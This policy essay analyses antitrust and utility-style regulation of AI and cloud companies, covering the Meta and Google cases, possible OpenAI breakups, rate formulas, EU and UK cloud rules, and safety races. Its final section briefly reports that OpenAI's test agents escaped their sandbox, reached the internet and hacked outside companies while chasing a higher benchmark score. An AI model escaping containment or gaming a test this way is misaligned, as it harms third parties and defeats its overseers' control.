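The FTC's case against Meta challenged acquisitions, which courts have traditionally considered the best ground for a breakup. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the FTC sued in 2020 to undo both deals. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency. He held that it had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of whether it had one earlier, and that it had failed to do so because Facebook and Instagram now competed with TikTok and YouTube.

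Boasberg therefore never had to decide on a remedy. The FTC appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others have urged the appeals court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. The ruling matters for AI because a purchase that shapes a young market can escape challenge under the Sherman Act if new rivals appear before trial. The ranking of the leading AI developers has already changed several times since 2023.

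### Google's advertising technology

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolized two markets in the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. She also found that Google had illegally tied DFP, its product for managing a website's advertising space, to AdX, which runs the auctions for that space.

The Justice Department and 17 states asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winning bid in DFP, and sell the rest of DFP if that proved necessary. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reports that she rejected all three requests in a two-page order on September 2, 2026.

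In her full opinion, released two weeks later, Brinkema called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed," according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she thought a sale would be too complex, that data sharing and compatibility rules would do the same job, and that courts do not order sales in tying cases. She also criticized the government for asking for a sale without a committed buyer. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business, which is normal for any acquisition.

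One finding in Brinkema's April ruling had also weakened the case for a sale. She found that the government had failed to show that Google's purchases of two advertising companies, DoubleClick and Admeld, were anticompetitive, according to NewsNation's *Google's digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly*. The government therefore could not ask her simply to undo an unlawful purchase.

AI was another reason for caution. Google had argued in its brief that AI was already changing competition in advertising. Brinkema wrote that AI had changed advertising technology less than search, but that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to dismantle the business. Digiday reports that during the trial she had also said nobody knew what the market would look like in three to five years, and that appeals could delay a sale for longer than that.

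The government's abandoned case against IBM shows that her worry was reasonable. But AI could make six years of conduct rules outdated just as easily. The better argument for starting with rules is that a court can change them later but cannot easily reverse a sale.

Under Brinkema's order, Google has to make AdX and DFP work with Prebid, an open-source system for bidding on advertising space, and AdX has to send live bids to competitors' versions of DFP. Google's tool for advertisers may not favor AdX. The Department of Justice (2026) called this substantial relief, although it had asked for 15 years of rules and got six. In its brief, the department had warned that conduct rules would turn the court and the government's lawyers into "ad tech bureaucrats" who had to make Google act against its own interests. A breakup can also require long supervision, as when a court supervised AT&T's former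 local companies for 12 years after 1984.

### The appeals and the critics

All three cases are on appeal. In the search case, the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) asks for a ban on payments for default placement but does not contest the refusal to order a sale of Chrome. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the verdict and objects to the data-sharing rules and the inclusion of AI products. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026. Google has also appealed in the advertising case, and the Justice Department said in September that it was still considering its options.

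The government has therefore lost all three of its recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and its cases against Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial. The search ruling did little to discourage investors. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that the share price of Google's parent company rose 45 percent in the year after the ruling, although enthusiasm for its AI products probably explains much of the rise.

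Barry Lynn, who directs the Open Markets Institute, called the two Google remedies "cowardice" in an interview with Hendrix (2026) for *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* He thought the judges had failed to follow their own findings because Google had surrounded them with an echo chamber. Lynn still considered the lawsuits a great victory, partly because they had kept Google from making more disruptive acquisitions.

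Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's Tech Policy Clinic and used to work for a state attorney general, puts more of the blame on the government. He argues that its lawyers concentrated on proving the violation and hoped the remedy would follow. They lacked engineers who could answer Google's claim that its systems were nearly impossible to separate. Kshirsagar pointed out that Google advertises Gemini as very good at rewriting software, and asked why separating its own systems should take so long. Lynn largely agreed, and added that the case had suffered when the Trump administration's team took it over.

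Mehta's opinion supports Kshirsagar on the facts. Mehta relied on a Google executive and a technical expert to describe how deeply Chrome depends on the company's systems. He also wrote that the government had offered no evidence that selling Android was feasible, and that even its own economist thought a sale went too far. But better engineers could not have answered his main objection, which was that the illegal contracts had not caused enough of Google's dominance. Kshirsagar's criticism fits the advertising case better, because Brinkema gave more weight to complexity and the lack of a buyer. Lynn's charge of cowardice is harder to support, at least against Mehta, because he applied a test that an appeals court had set 24 years earlier.

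### Splitting one developer in two

Antitrust law makes it hard to break up a frontier AI developer. American courts rarely infer monopoly power from a market share below half, and OpenAI used only about 28 percent of the leading developers' compute at the end of 2025. No court has found that a developer monopolizes AI models, but one could if a company pulled far ahead and then excluded its rivals.

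Suppose that happened, and a court divided OpenAI evenly. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the Microsoft figures for mid-2026.

| What OpenAI has | Can both successors have all of it? | Result of an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the file of numbers that training produces | Yes, as copies | Two companies sell the same model |
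| Compute equal to 1.74 million H100 chips | No | 870,000 each |
| Research staff | No | Employees choose a side or leave |
| A promise to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | No | About $125 billion each |
| Microsoft as a 27 percent owner | Yes | Both companies have the same large shareholder |

If OpenAI were broken up, each successor could receive a copy of the same model weights. The successors could then offer identical products to the same customers on the first day, so they would probably cut prices quickly. Standard Oil's successors, by contrast, received refineries in different places, and real competition among them took about twenty years to develop. The breakup of IG Farben is a closer parallel, because the Allies gave its successors overlapping technologies, and patenting rose.

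The next model would be harder. Each successor would have less compute than Meta, which had the equivalent of 1 million chips. Goldstein and Salib's rule of thumb, that performance doubles when compute rises a thousandfold, gives a rough estimate of the loss:

performance ∝ compute^0.1

0.5^0.1 ≈ 0.93

A company with half the compute would therefore train a model about 93 percent as good at predicting text. If the cost of a frontier training run keeps doubling about every eight months, each successor would be about eight months behind the undivided company in the training runs it could afford. The successors might raise more money and catch up. If they didn't, the court would have replaced the leading company with two that trailed the frontier, and customers would get cheaper models now but slower progress at the frontier.

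Research staff are harder to divide than chips. A court can assign a contract to one company, but it cannot stop a researcher from quitting to join Google. But former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 without OpenAI's weights, and it became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. This suggests that a skilled team with enough money can matter more than a copy of the current model, though much of Anthropic's money came from Google and Amazon.

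A forced license would therefore achieve much of what a split could do for prices. The developer would have to let competitors run its model for a fee, but nobody would have to divide the chips or the staff. Even a license might need strong evidence. After the Microsoft appeal, the trial court treated an order to give away the company's technology as equivalent to a forced sale, so it allowed Microsoft to charge a reasonable royalty. A license would also raise a safety problem, separate from prices, by putting powerful models in more hands.

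OpenAI also lacks the internal boundaries that made Standard Oil and AT&T practical to divide. It uses its researchers, engineers and chips for the same few models. Courts have rarely divided a company that had neither coordinated with rivals nor grown by merger. Microsoft would own part of each successor, which would weaken competition between them, as common ownership did after the 1911 decrees, unless the court made it sell its stake in one of them.

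### Separating cloud from models

Separation would address a different problem, which is that cloud companies have an incentive to favor their own models over those of the developers they supply. Narechania and Sitaraman list this favoritism among the harms of an unregulated AI oligopoly, along with the copying of customers' products. If the cloud companies had no models of their own, they would lose most of their reason to do either.

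AI Now's options would divide the companies in different ways. If cloud companies were banned from making foundation models, Google would have to sell or spin off Gemini and the team that builds it. If Google instead had to sell its cloud business, which rents compute to others, it could keep its models.

Either division would be hard for Google, because it uses the chips it designs for both its models and its cloud customers. Mehta's worry about Chrome would apply more strongly to Gemini, since an independent Gemini would have to rent an enormous amount of compute, probably from Google. It would then depend on Google much as Anthropic does now. Dividing Amazon or Microsoft would be easier, because the most important models on their clouds come from other companies.

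The boundary between the two businesses is also moving. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the industry's basic structure is stable enough to regulate even though the technology changes fast. They seem right about the layers of the supply chain, but companies move between those layers. Both Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, now have a small share of the cloud market. A strict rule would force both companies to choose between developing models and selling cloud services. If it also stopped developers from building data centers for their own use, it would prolong the dependence on cloud companies that it was meant to reduce. A narrower rule could bar companies that sell their own models only from renting compute to rival developers. But that would stop Google, one of the largest suppliers, from renting compute to Anthropic.

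The best precedent is AT&T, whose breakup worked because everyone needed its local lines and other firms were ready to compete. Many firms are ready to compete in AI too, but they depend less on any one cloud provider. A developer that Amazon treats badly can turn to Microsoft, Google, Oracle or a specialist such as CoreWeave, although it may wait months for enough chips. Separating AI developers from cloud providers would also leave the number of large cloud companies unchanged, so it would do little to lower the high price of compute.

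A court could order separation only after finding a violation, so in practice Congress would probably have to require it by statute. Congress did something similar in 1935, when it broke up the holding companies that owned electric utilities. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to lawsuits brought after harm occurs, and they warn that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench their power. The Google search case supports their concern about delay. The government sued in October 2020, and more than six years later the appeals court still has not ruled.

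### Undoing the cloud companies' stakes

Selling shares is much simpler than dividing a business. Anthropic's stock has traded publicly since November 2026, so Amazon and Google could sell their stakes without separating any staff, software or data centers. Their stakes were worth about $420 billion at the public offering price, so a court would probably have to allow a gradual sale. The developers would keep the money the cloud companies have already invested, because buyers would pay the cloud companies for existing shares.

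The law is also more favorable here. The Clayton Act covers purchases of part of a company, and Mehta's opinion cites a case that looks much like the present one, in which the chemical company du Pont had bought a large block of stock in General Motors, one of its customers. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Clayton Act, and in 1961 it required du Pont to give up all of the stock. It wrote that undoing the purchase was a natural remedy, and that even severe economic hardship was no reason to refuse complete divestiture if a court found it necessary.

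In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (2026), the economist Sumit Sharma argues for using this route and points to the 2023 federal merger guidelines, which specifically address minority stakes. Emails made public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI support the argument. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that his worst case was OpenAI leaving Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's and then sharing a big innovation with a competitor. During OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, Microsoft executives also gave their views on who should sit on its board.

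The Clayton Act exempts stock that a company buys solely as an investment and does not use to reduce competition. Scott's email makes that exemption harder for Microsoft to claim. The email is weaker evidence that Microsoft's stake harms competition, since wanting to keep a large customer is ordinary business, and OpenAI has since signed a deal with Amazon's cloud. A case against Amazon and Google would be harder, because their Anthropic shares carry no votes. The government would have to show that the stakes reduce competition in some other way, for example by giving Amazon less reason to want a price war between Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which it partly owns.

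Sharma also argues that the stakes endanger the wider economy. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings, and Google's parent company reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains on paper. If AI valuations collapsed, the same companies would report losses. Selling the stakes would move that risk to other shareholders, not remove it. The cloud companies would also still be exposed as suppliers, because they have built data centers for developers that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

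Of the possible breakups, making cloud companies sell their shares in AI developers would best separate ownership, which the 1911 breakups failed to do, because the shares could go to new owners with no interest in a rival. It would do much less to reduce developers' dependence on cloud companies. Anthropic would still be bound by its spending commitments to Amazon and Google and would still reach many business customers through their marketplaces. The cloud companies might also invest less in new developers if they expected to have to sell later, and a newcomer that needs billions of dollars for chips has few other sources of funding. A narrower order could let them keep investing but limit the terms attached to the money, such as exclusive rights and minimum spending.

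## Regulating AI providers like utilities

Anthropic would still rent most of its compute from a few large companies even if Amazon and Google sold their shares in it. Utility regulation leaves that kind of dependence in place and controls its terms. Regulators of railroads, electricity and telephones mainly set prices, required companies to serve all customers on equal terms, made networks connect with each other, and decided who could enter the market. Most of these tools fit the companies that rent out compute better than the companies that make models.

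### Setting prices

Narechania and Sitaraman want lawmakers to consider, for AI, all the tools that American law has developed for networks, platforms and utilities, including rate regulation. Phenomenal World's *After Antitrust* proposes a single price agency that would cover AI along with everything else.

A utility regulator usually starts from a company's costs and works out how much it may collect from customers in a year:

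allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × capital)

Depreciation is the part of the investment that wears out or goes out of date during the year. Capital is the part customers have not yet paid back, and the allowed return is the percentage investors may earn on it. The regulator divides the total by expected sales to get a price.

Suppose a regulator applied this formula to a data center and to a model, with an allowed return of 10 percent. The data center cost $10 billion, of which $6 billion went to chips that last five years and $4 billion to buildings and power equipment that last twenty. It costs $1 billion a year to run. The model has the costs that Goldstein and Salib guess for GPT-5, $1 billion for training and $5 billion a year for answering users, and a better model replaces it after one year.

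- Data center: 1 + (6/5 + 4/20) + 0.10 × 10 = $3.4 billion
- Model: 5 + 1 + 0.10 × 1 = $6.1 billion

| | Data center | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed revenue in the first year | $3.4 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Capital still to recover after a year | $8.6 billion | None |
| Actual return if running costs are 20 percent below forecast | 12 percent | 110 percent |
| Actual return if running costs are 20 percent above forecast | 8 percent | −90 percent |

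Most of the model's cost comes from running it, so there is little capital to absorb a mistake. A regulator that misjudged running costs by a fifth would either more than double the company's money or wipe out nearly all of its investment. Errors of that size are likely while the cost of running language models is changing so quickly.

The regulator would also have to guess how long the model will last. If it assumed three years, it would allow only a third of the training cost in the first year, and the company would lose the other $667 million if the model became obsolete after one year. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs. A company that needs two $1 billion attempts to get one good model has spent $2 billion, but the formula would allow it only $1.1 billion above running costs if only the successful attempt counts. If failures count too, customers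 would pay for them even if the company had been careless.

Data centers suit the formula much better, though not as well as power plants do. If the chips lasted three years instead of five, the allowed revenue would rise from $3.4 billion to $4.2 billion, which gives companies good reason to argue for the shorter life. The problem of unnecessary spending that Averch and Johnson described also applies.

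A price ceiling also doesn't increase the supply of chips. When compute is scarce, a low price attracts more buyers than the cloud company can serve, so the company chooses among them and might well favor its own model developers. Price control for compute would therefore need a rule about who gets served.

### Serving rivals on equal terms

Regulators forbade railroads to give favored shippers secret discounts. A similar rule for cloud providers would stop Google from giving its own model developers new chips sooner, or on better terms, than it gives them to Anthropic. Among model developers, the rule would apply to those that sell both access to a model and a product built on it. For example, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code competes with Cursor and other tools that run on Anthropic's models.

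Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has found a clear case of unequal terms in cloud computing. According to its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its key business software than it charged customers of its own cloud, so customers paid more to run that software on a rival cloud.

Unfair treatment is often hard to identify because equal-terms rules usually protect only customers in similar situations, and a customer as large as OpenAI is not in the same situation as a start-up. A rule that allows discounts for large commitments will do little for small developers, but one that forbids them will give developers less reason to sign the long contracts that help pay for data centers.

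### A model of suppliers that favor their own products

In *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), Gaston Besanson of Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires uses a formal model to ask when an AI company would give its rivals worse service. The paper focuses on inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. In the formal model, one supplier sells inference to several identical app makers and also runs its own app. Each app's quality depends on the inference it gets and on its maker's effort. Customers choose among the apps by quality, price and random differences in taste. The supplier sets the quality of service to each app, and a rival is more likely to enter the market if it expects good service.

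The supplier gains customers by giving rivals slower or less reliable service, but it loses access fees when they stay away. The difference between the quality it gives itself and the quality it gives them is:

gap = (1/γ) × {αmS[(1 − S) + s] − pρη/q}

The first term in the braces is the gain from winning customers. It grows with α, the share of an app's quality that depends on inference, and with m, the supplier's profit margin on its own app. S is the market share of the supplier's app, and s is the share of each rival's app. The second term is the access fees the supplier loses. It depends on the access fee p, the chance ρ that a rival enters, how strongly entry responds to quality (η) and the quality q that rivals get. γ measures how quickly better service becomes more expensive. Favoritism is profitable when the first term is larger, so a company that earns most of its money from selling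 access has little reason to degrade that access.

This reasoning is sound, and Besanson expects the basic trade-off to hold in other versions of the model. The numbers for particular companies are much less reliable. Besanson estimates gaps of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, on a scale where quality runs from 0 to 1, and says that readers can reproduce these figures from the listed values. Readers cannot reproduce Google's figure, because with the listed values (α = 0.8, m = 0.4, γ = 1 and 20 rivals) the first term cannot exceed about 0.08, whatever Google's market share is. The formula also omits the score for how many other products a company owns, although Besanson says the ranking depends heavily on it.

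Besanson would regulate a supplier only if customers depend on its inference, it competes with them in several kinds of product, they would find it hard to leave, and it has demonstrably discriminated. The paper lists Google and OpenAI as meeting all four conditions, but when it appeared in April 2026, nobody had systematically measured the difference in service, so the case against both companies was still unproven on Besanson's own test.

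A designated supplier would have four duties:

- It must give outside customers about the same speed, reliability and usage limits as its own products get. Besanson would tolerate small differences.
- If its assistant sends users to other services, it must keep records that an auditor can check.
- It must offer similar customers fair terms and not punish those who also use its competitors.
- If it reserves a stronger model for some customers, it must publish its reasons and a path to wider release, and it must not leave out competitors for commercial reasons.

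Besanson calculates that Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was exclusive enough to trigger the last duty, but that it met the duty's conditions because Anthropic had explained the restriction, committed to a wider release and included Google and Microsoft among its partners.

Besanson recommends these duties over structural separation, calling separation a last resort because it would destroy the savings from using the same infrastructure for a company's own products and its customers'. Besanson also rejects cost-based prices, arguing that they reduce innovation, and considers antitrust suits, which take five to ten years each, too slow to rely on alone. None of the paper's six formal results compares these options, and its baseline calculation sets the savings from shared infrastructure to zero. The ranking is a reasonable policy judgment, but the model does not establish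 it. AT&T's history counts against the ranking, since the breakup worked there after conduct rules had failed.

Enforcing equal service would also be difficult. An auditor could send the same requests through a company's own app and through the service it sells to outsiders, at the same time of day, for months. But the app may add hidden instructions, search results or stored answers, some of which are legitimate features. In early 2026 developers complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected the company had moved compute to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a shortage of capacity or a change in how people used the model could look the same from outside.

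### Making it easier to switch

Interoperability rules require a company to make its products work with competitors' products. Together with rules on switching, they let customers leave a supplier that treats them badly, so the regulator has less need to judge prices or service. The main obstacles to switching cloud providers are fees for moving data out, known as egress fees, and technical features that work on only one company's cloud. Switching between models is easier because businesses can buy software that sends each request to whichever developer's model they prefer, although a product built closely around one model is still hard to move.

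Europe has gone furthest in applying such rules to cloud companies. The Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. Companies normally qualify by size, with thresholds that include at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies had avoided the law because they sell mainly through business contracts, which makes individual users hard to count.

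On November 18, 2025, the European Commission opened inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers anyway. It designated both on December 8, 2026, the first cloud services to come under the law. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* explains that they are the largest cloud providers in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and use proprietary technology that makes it hard for customers to leave. The Commission thinks their large investments in AI reinforce this position.

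Both companies have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual turnover if they do not. As Kirkwood explains, a gatekeeper may not restrict its users from switching between software services that they reach through its platform, and it must let them move their data continuously and in real time. The ban on restrictions might help a business that uses Amazon's cloud but wants another company's AI model. Few of the law's other duties suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still conducting a third inquiry into whether the law can deal with the industry's problems. The EU's Data Act covers switching fees separately, and GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) notes a January deadline for them.

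*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft complained the Commission had left out Google's cloud. Microsoft has an interest in burdening a rival, but its complaint has some merit for AI. Although Google's cloud is smaller, Google also makes leading models and rents compute to one of its main competitors in AI. The Commission chose its gatekeepers to address a different problem, their hold on ordinary business customers.

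Britain has relied on negotiation so far. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power and up to 40 percent of British cloud spending. It recommended that the CMA's board consider formal investigations, which could lead to "strategic market status" and binding rules. In March 2026 the board instead accepted changes the companies had offered. Both agreed to drop egress fees for customers who switch, to lower them for customers who use several clouds, and to connect their data centers directly with each other's and Google's. Tech Policy Press points out that these commitments are not binding and came three years after the first inquiry began.

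By October, AWS and Microsoft had both connected to rival data centers, starting with Google's, and dropped the switching fees. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another. The CMA plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a formal cloud investigation. On November 19 it asked cloud developers for evidence on the login and software-management systems they use (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026), with replies due on December 3 (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

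The companies did not offer to change everything the inquiry had criticized. The CMA saw no material progress on the prices Microsoft charges rival clouds for its software, and in May 2026 it opened a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, a status that would also let it examine whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets February 13, 2027, as the deadline for a final ruling.

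These measures will help ordinary businesses more than frontier developers. Cheaper data transfers neither release Anthropic from its spending commitments to Amazon and Google nor create spare chips at another cloud. Rewriting code may become less of an obstacle, since the CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering needed to move between clouds.

### Licenses to enter the market

An entry license, like the one Wisconsin required of electric companies, lets a regulator keep out new companies it thinks the market does not need. Few people now propose such licenses for AI on economic grounds, and most plans to license developers aim at safety.

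The economic case for entry licenses would be that they prevent duplicate training runs. If Goldstein and Salib's guesses about GPT-5's costs are right, the savings would probably be too small to justify giving up competition.

Licensing decisions also take time. MCI waited six years for the FCC to decide on its application. If the cost of the largest training runs keeps rising at its recent pace, it would double nine times in that long, and an applicant's plans would be useless by the time it got a decision.

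Other rules can also lead regulators to restrict entry, as happened when they protected the long-distance profits that paid for AT&T's cheap local calls. If a government made cloud companies sell compute cheaply to universities and start-ups and recover the cost from large customers, those customers would look for a new supplier without that obligation. The regulator would then face the same pressure to keep that supplier out of the market.

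### Would regulation slow innovation?

A price rule would weaken the incentive Goldstein and Salib want to protect, which is the prospect of temporary profits from a better model. In the example above, the regulated company could expect to earn $100 million on a successful billion-dollar training run, far less than the cost of one failed run. Their objection seems decisive against cost-based pricing for frontier models.

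The argument for high profits is much less persuasive against rules that make switching easier. Goldstein and Salib want high profits to last only until followers catch up, and followers need customers who are free to leave the leader. Narechania and Sitaraman add that regulation can encourage innovation by companies that build on AI models, and that the present market structure may discourage it. The surge of telephone patents from other companies after 1984 supports their claim, though it followed a breakup.

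Equal-terms duties fall between the two. Besanson argues that requiring perfectly equal service would be a mistake if a company invests more in infrastructure when it can favor its own products, and suggests tolerating a difference of 0.10 to 0.15 on the paper's quality scale. Those figures are Besanson's judgment, informed by other industries, and were not derived.

Price controls on compute might discourage investment if the allowed return is below what investors require, or encourage too much if it is above. The largest data center owners are already spending heavily without a guaranteed return, so discouraging investment would do more harm than it would in an industry that wasn't growing.

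### Capture

Wilson's warning about regulatory capture applies more to some of these tools than to others. Companies would gain most from capturing entry licensing, which can exclude competitors entirely, and nearly as much from capturing minimum prices. They would gain little from capturing a rule that makes it easier for customers to leave, unless they could weaken the rule.

Britain's negotiations with Amazon and Microsoft show how a regulator might weaken its rules without bribery. The CMA calls its method "participative", and the companies submitted the list of changes that its board accepted. The government had also told the CMA to use its powers to support economic growth. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, recused himself from the decision. His recusal dealt with a personal conflict of interest, but a regulator can also come to depend on companies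 for proposals and evidence.

On a more favorable reading, the CMA's informal approach gets results faster than a formal one. The companies changed their fees and connected their data centers within about six months, while the formal investigation of Microsoft's software will take nine months before the CMA can impose any rule. The CMA also collects evidence directly from customers and competitors. But Microsoft offered nothing substantial on its software prices, which probably matter more to its profits than egress fees do. Roosevelt's informal understanding with U.S. Steel also worked only as far as the company wanted it to, though the CMA at least reviews progress publicly and can start a formal case.

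Amazon's promise to sue suggests that the European Commission has not been captured, but it is also a reminder that courts limited the early railroad commission and the FTC.

### Comparison with earlier regulation

Earlier commissions did best with products they could measure. Cloud companies sell hours of use on particular chips and gigabytes of storage, which a regulator can count. AI developers charge by the amount of text a model processes, which is also easy to count, but the value of that text depends on the model's ability. A developer could respond to a price ceiling by offering a weaker model that costs less to run.

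Regulation also worked better when technology changed slowly. Data centers change more slowly than models, though their chips go out of date within a few years. Rules about switching providers need less revision than regulated prices because they do not depend on cost forecasts. This may be why Europe and Britain regulated switching first. Even so, the cloud market had been developing for nearly two decades when the EU regulated it, and by then developers had signed contracts that run into the 2030s.

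Finally, regulators needed independent information, such as the standard accounts railroads had to keep. No regulator has comparable accounts for AI companies, and they would be hard to draw up for Google, whose model business gets its compute from another part of the company. A government that wanted to control prices or impose equal terms later could begin by requiring cloud companies to report what they charge their own AI divisions and how they allocate scarce chips. Roosevelt and Van Hise also put publicity before any power over prices.

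## Safety rules and the request for an antitrust exemption

Breakups and utility rules protect a company's customers and competitors, but a frontier AI model may also endanger people who never buy it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their closed test system, reached the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

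The trust debate hardly dealt with harm to people outside a transaction, which economists call a negative externality. Brandeis, Roosevelt and their allies worried about prices, competitors, workers' living conditions and control of the government. They came closest with adulterated food, but that mostly hurt the people who bought it.

Externalities complicate the case against monopoly. The usual complaint is that a monopolist sells too little in order to keep its price high. But if a product endangers bystanders, competing firms sell too much of it, because the harm falls on neither the seller nor the buyer. A monopolist that cut back its sales could then reduce the harm without intending to. This argument has limited force for AI, because a monopolist limits only what it sells. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any sale.

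### Would more rivals make AI more dangerous?

A developer that holds back a model for safety testing may lose customers and investors to one that does not. Developers might all be better off if they all slowed down, but each has reason to keep going whatever the others do. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls the likely result a race to the bottom. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a further reason to continue, since it would rather lead than let them lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

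Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race in a 2013 paper that Felstead cites. Each team in the model decides how much safety to give up for speed, and adding teams can raise the chance of a disaster. On this reasoning, a court that split OpenAI in two could make AI more dangerous even if it made AI cheaper.

Developers sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would delay its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. It later reported pausing training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The delay and the pause are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but both were short, and the pause followed an incident at OpenAI itself.

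Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do so, he writes, other companies take much more interest in that practice. Amodei is the only source for this, and Anthropic stands to benefit from the story. But if he is right, the effect depends on several companies competing for the same employees.

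Rivals can also check each other's work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety evaluations on the other's models. They tested only models already on the market, so the tests could not have caught an escape during development. Still, if there were only one developer, nobody outside it would have comparable skill to test its models.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year, racing raises this to 4 percent, and weak outside checks raise it to 6 percent. Suppose also that accidents at different developers are independent and that an accident counts as 100 units of harm if it reaches everyone.

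| Industry | Chance of at least one accident a year | Expected harm if size does not matter | Expected harm if it grows with a developer's share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful developer | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Three careful developers | 5.9% | 6 | 2 |
| Three developers racing | 11.5% | 12 | 4 |
| One developer with weak outside checks | 6% | 6 | 6 |

An engineered virus or a self-copying agent could do the same damage whichever company's model produced it, so each additional developer adds to the danger. A hidden flaw in a model that hospitals and banks rely on does damage in proportion to its users. For that kind of harm, three careful developers do no more damage on average than one, and they are much less likely to fail everyone at once. If each developer fails all its users in 2 percent of years, and the failures are independent, all three would fail in the same year only 0.0008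 percent of the time. The real protection is smaller because developers train their models in similar ways and may share a flaw.

The race argument therefore fits the most extreme dangers best. Even for those, its strength depends on how much competition raises each developer's risk compared with how much a lack of outside checks would raise a monopolist's, and nobody has good measurements of either effect.

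### The rules the companies proposed

In a policy paper in April 2026, OpenAI invoked the Progressive Era as a precedent. That precedent offers limited guidance because Progressives disagreed about whether to break up large firms or supervise them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company would welcome a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements." Such a framework is closest to Roosevelt's program among those of 1912, which Elbert Gary of U.S. Steel also liked.

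In June 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed mandatory testing of advanced AI models under a system modeled on aviation safety. The tests would cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) called the company's ideas far more ambitious than anything Washington was seriously considering.

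Aviation is an attractive model because it has become very safe, but it also shows how hard it is to test products independently in an industry with few firms. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to let developers do much of the testing, since they employ many of the people who understand frontier models best.

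In September Amodei also proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes teams with offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, and set a pace for frontier development in general.

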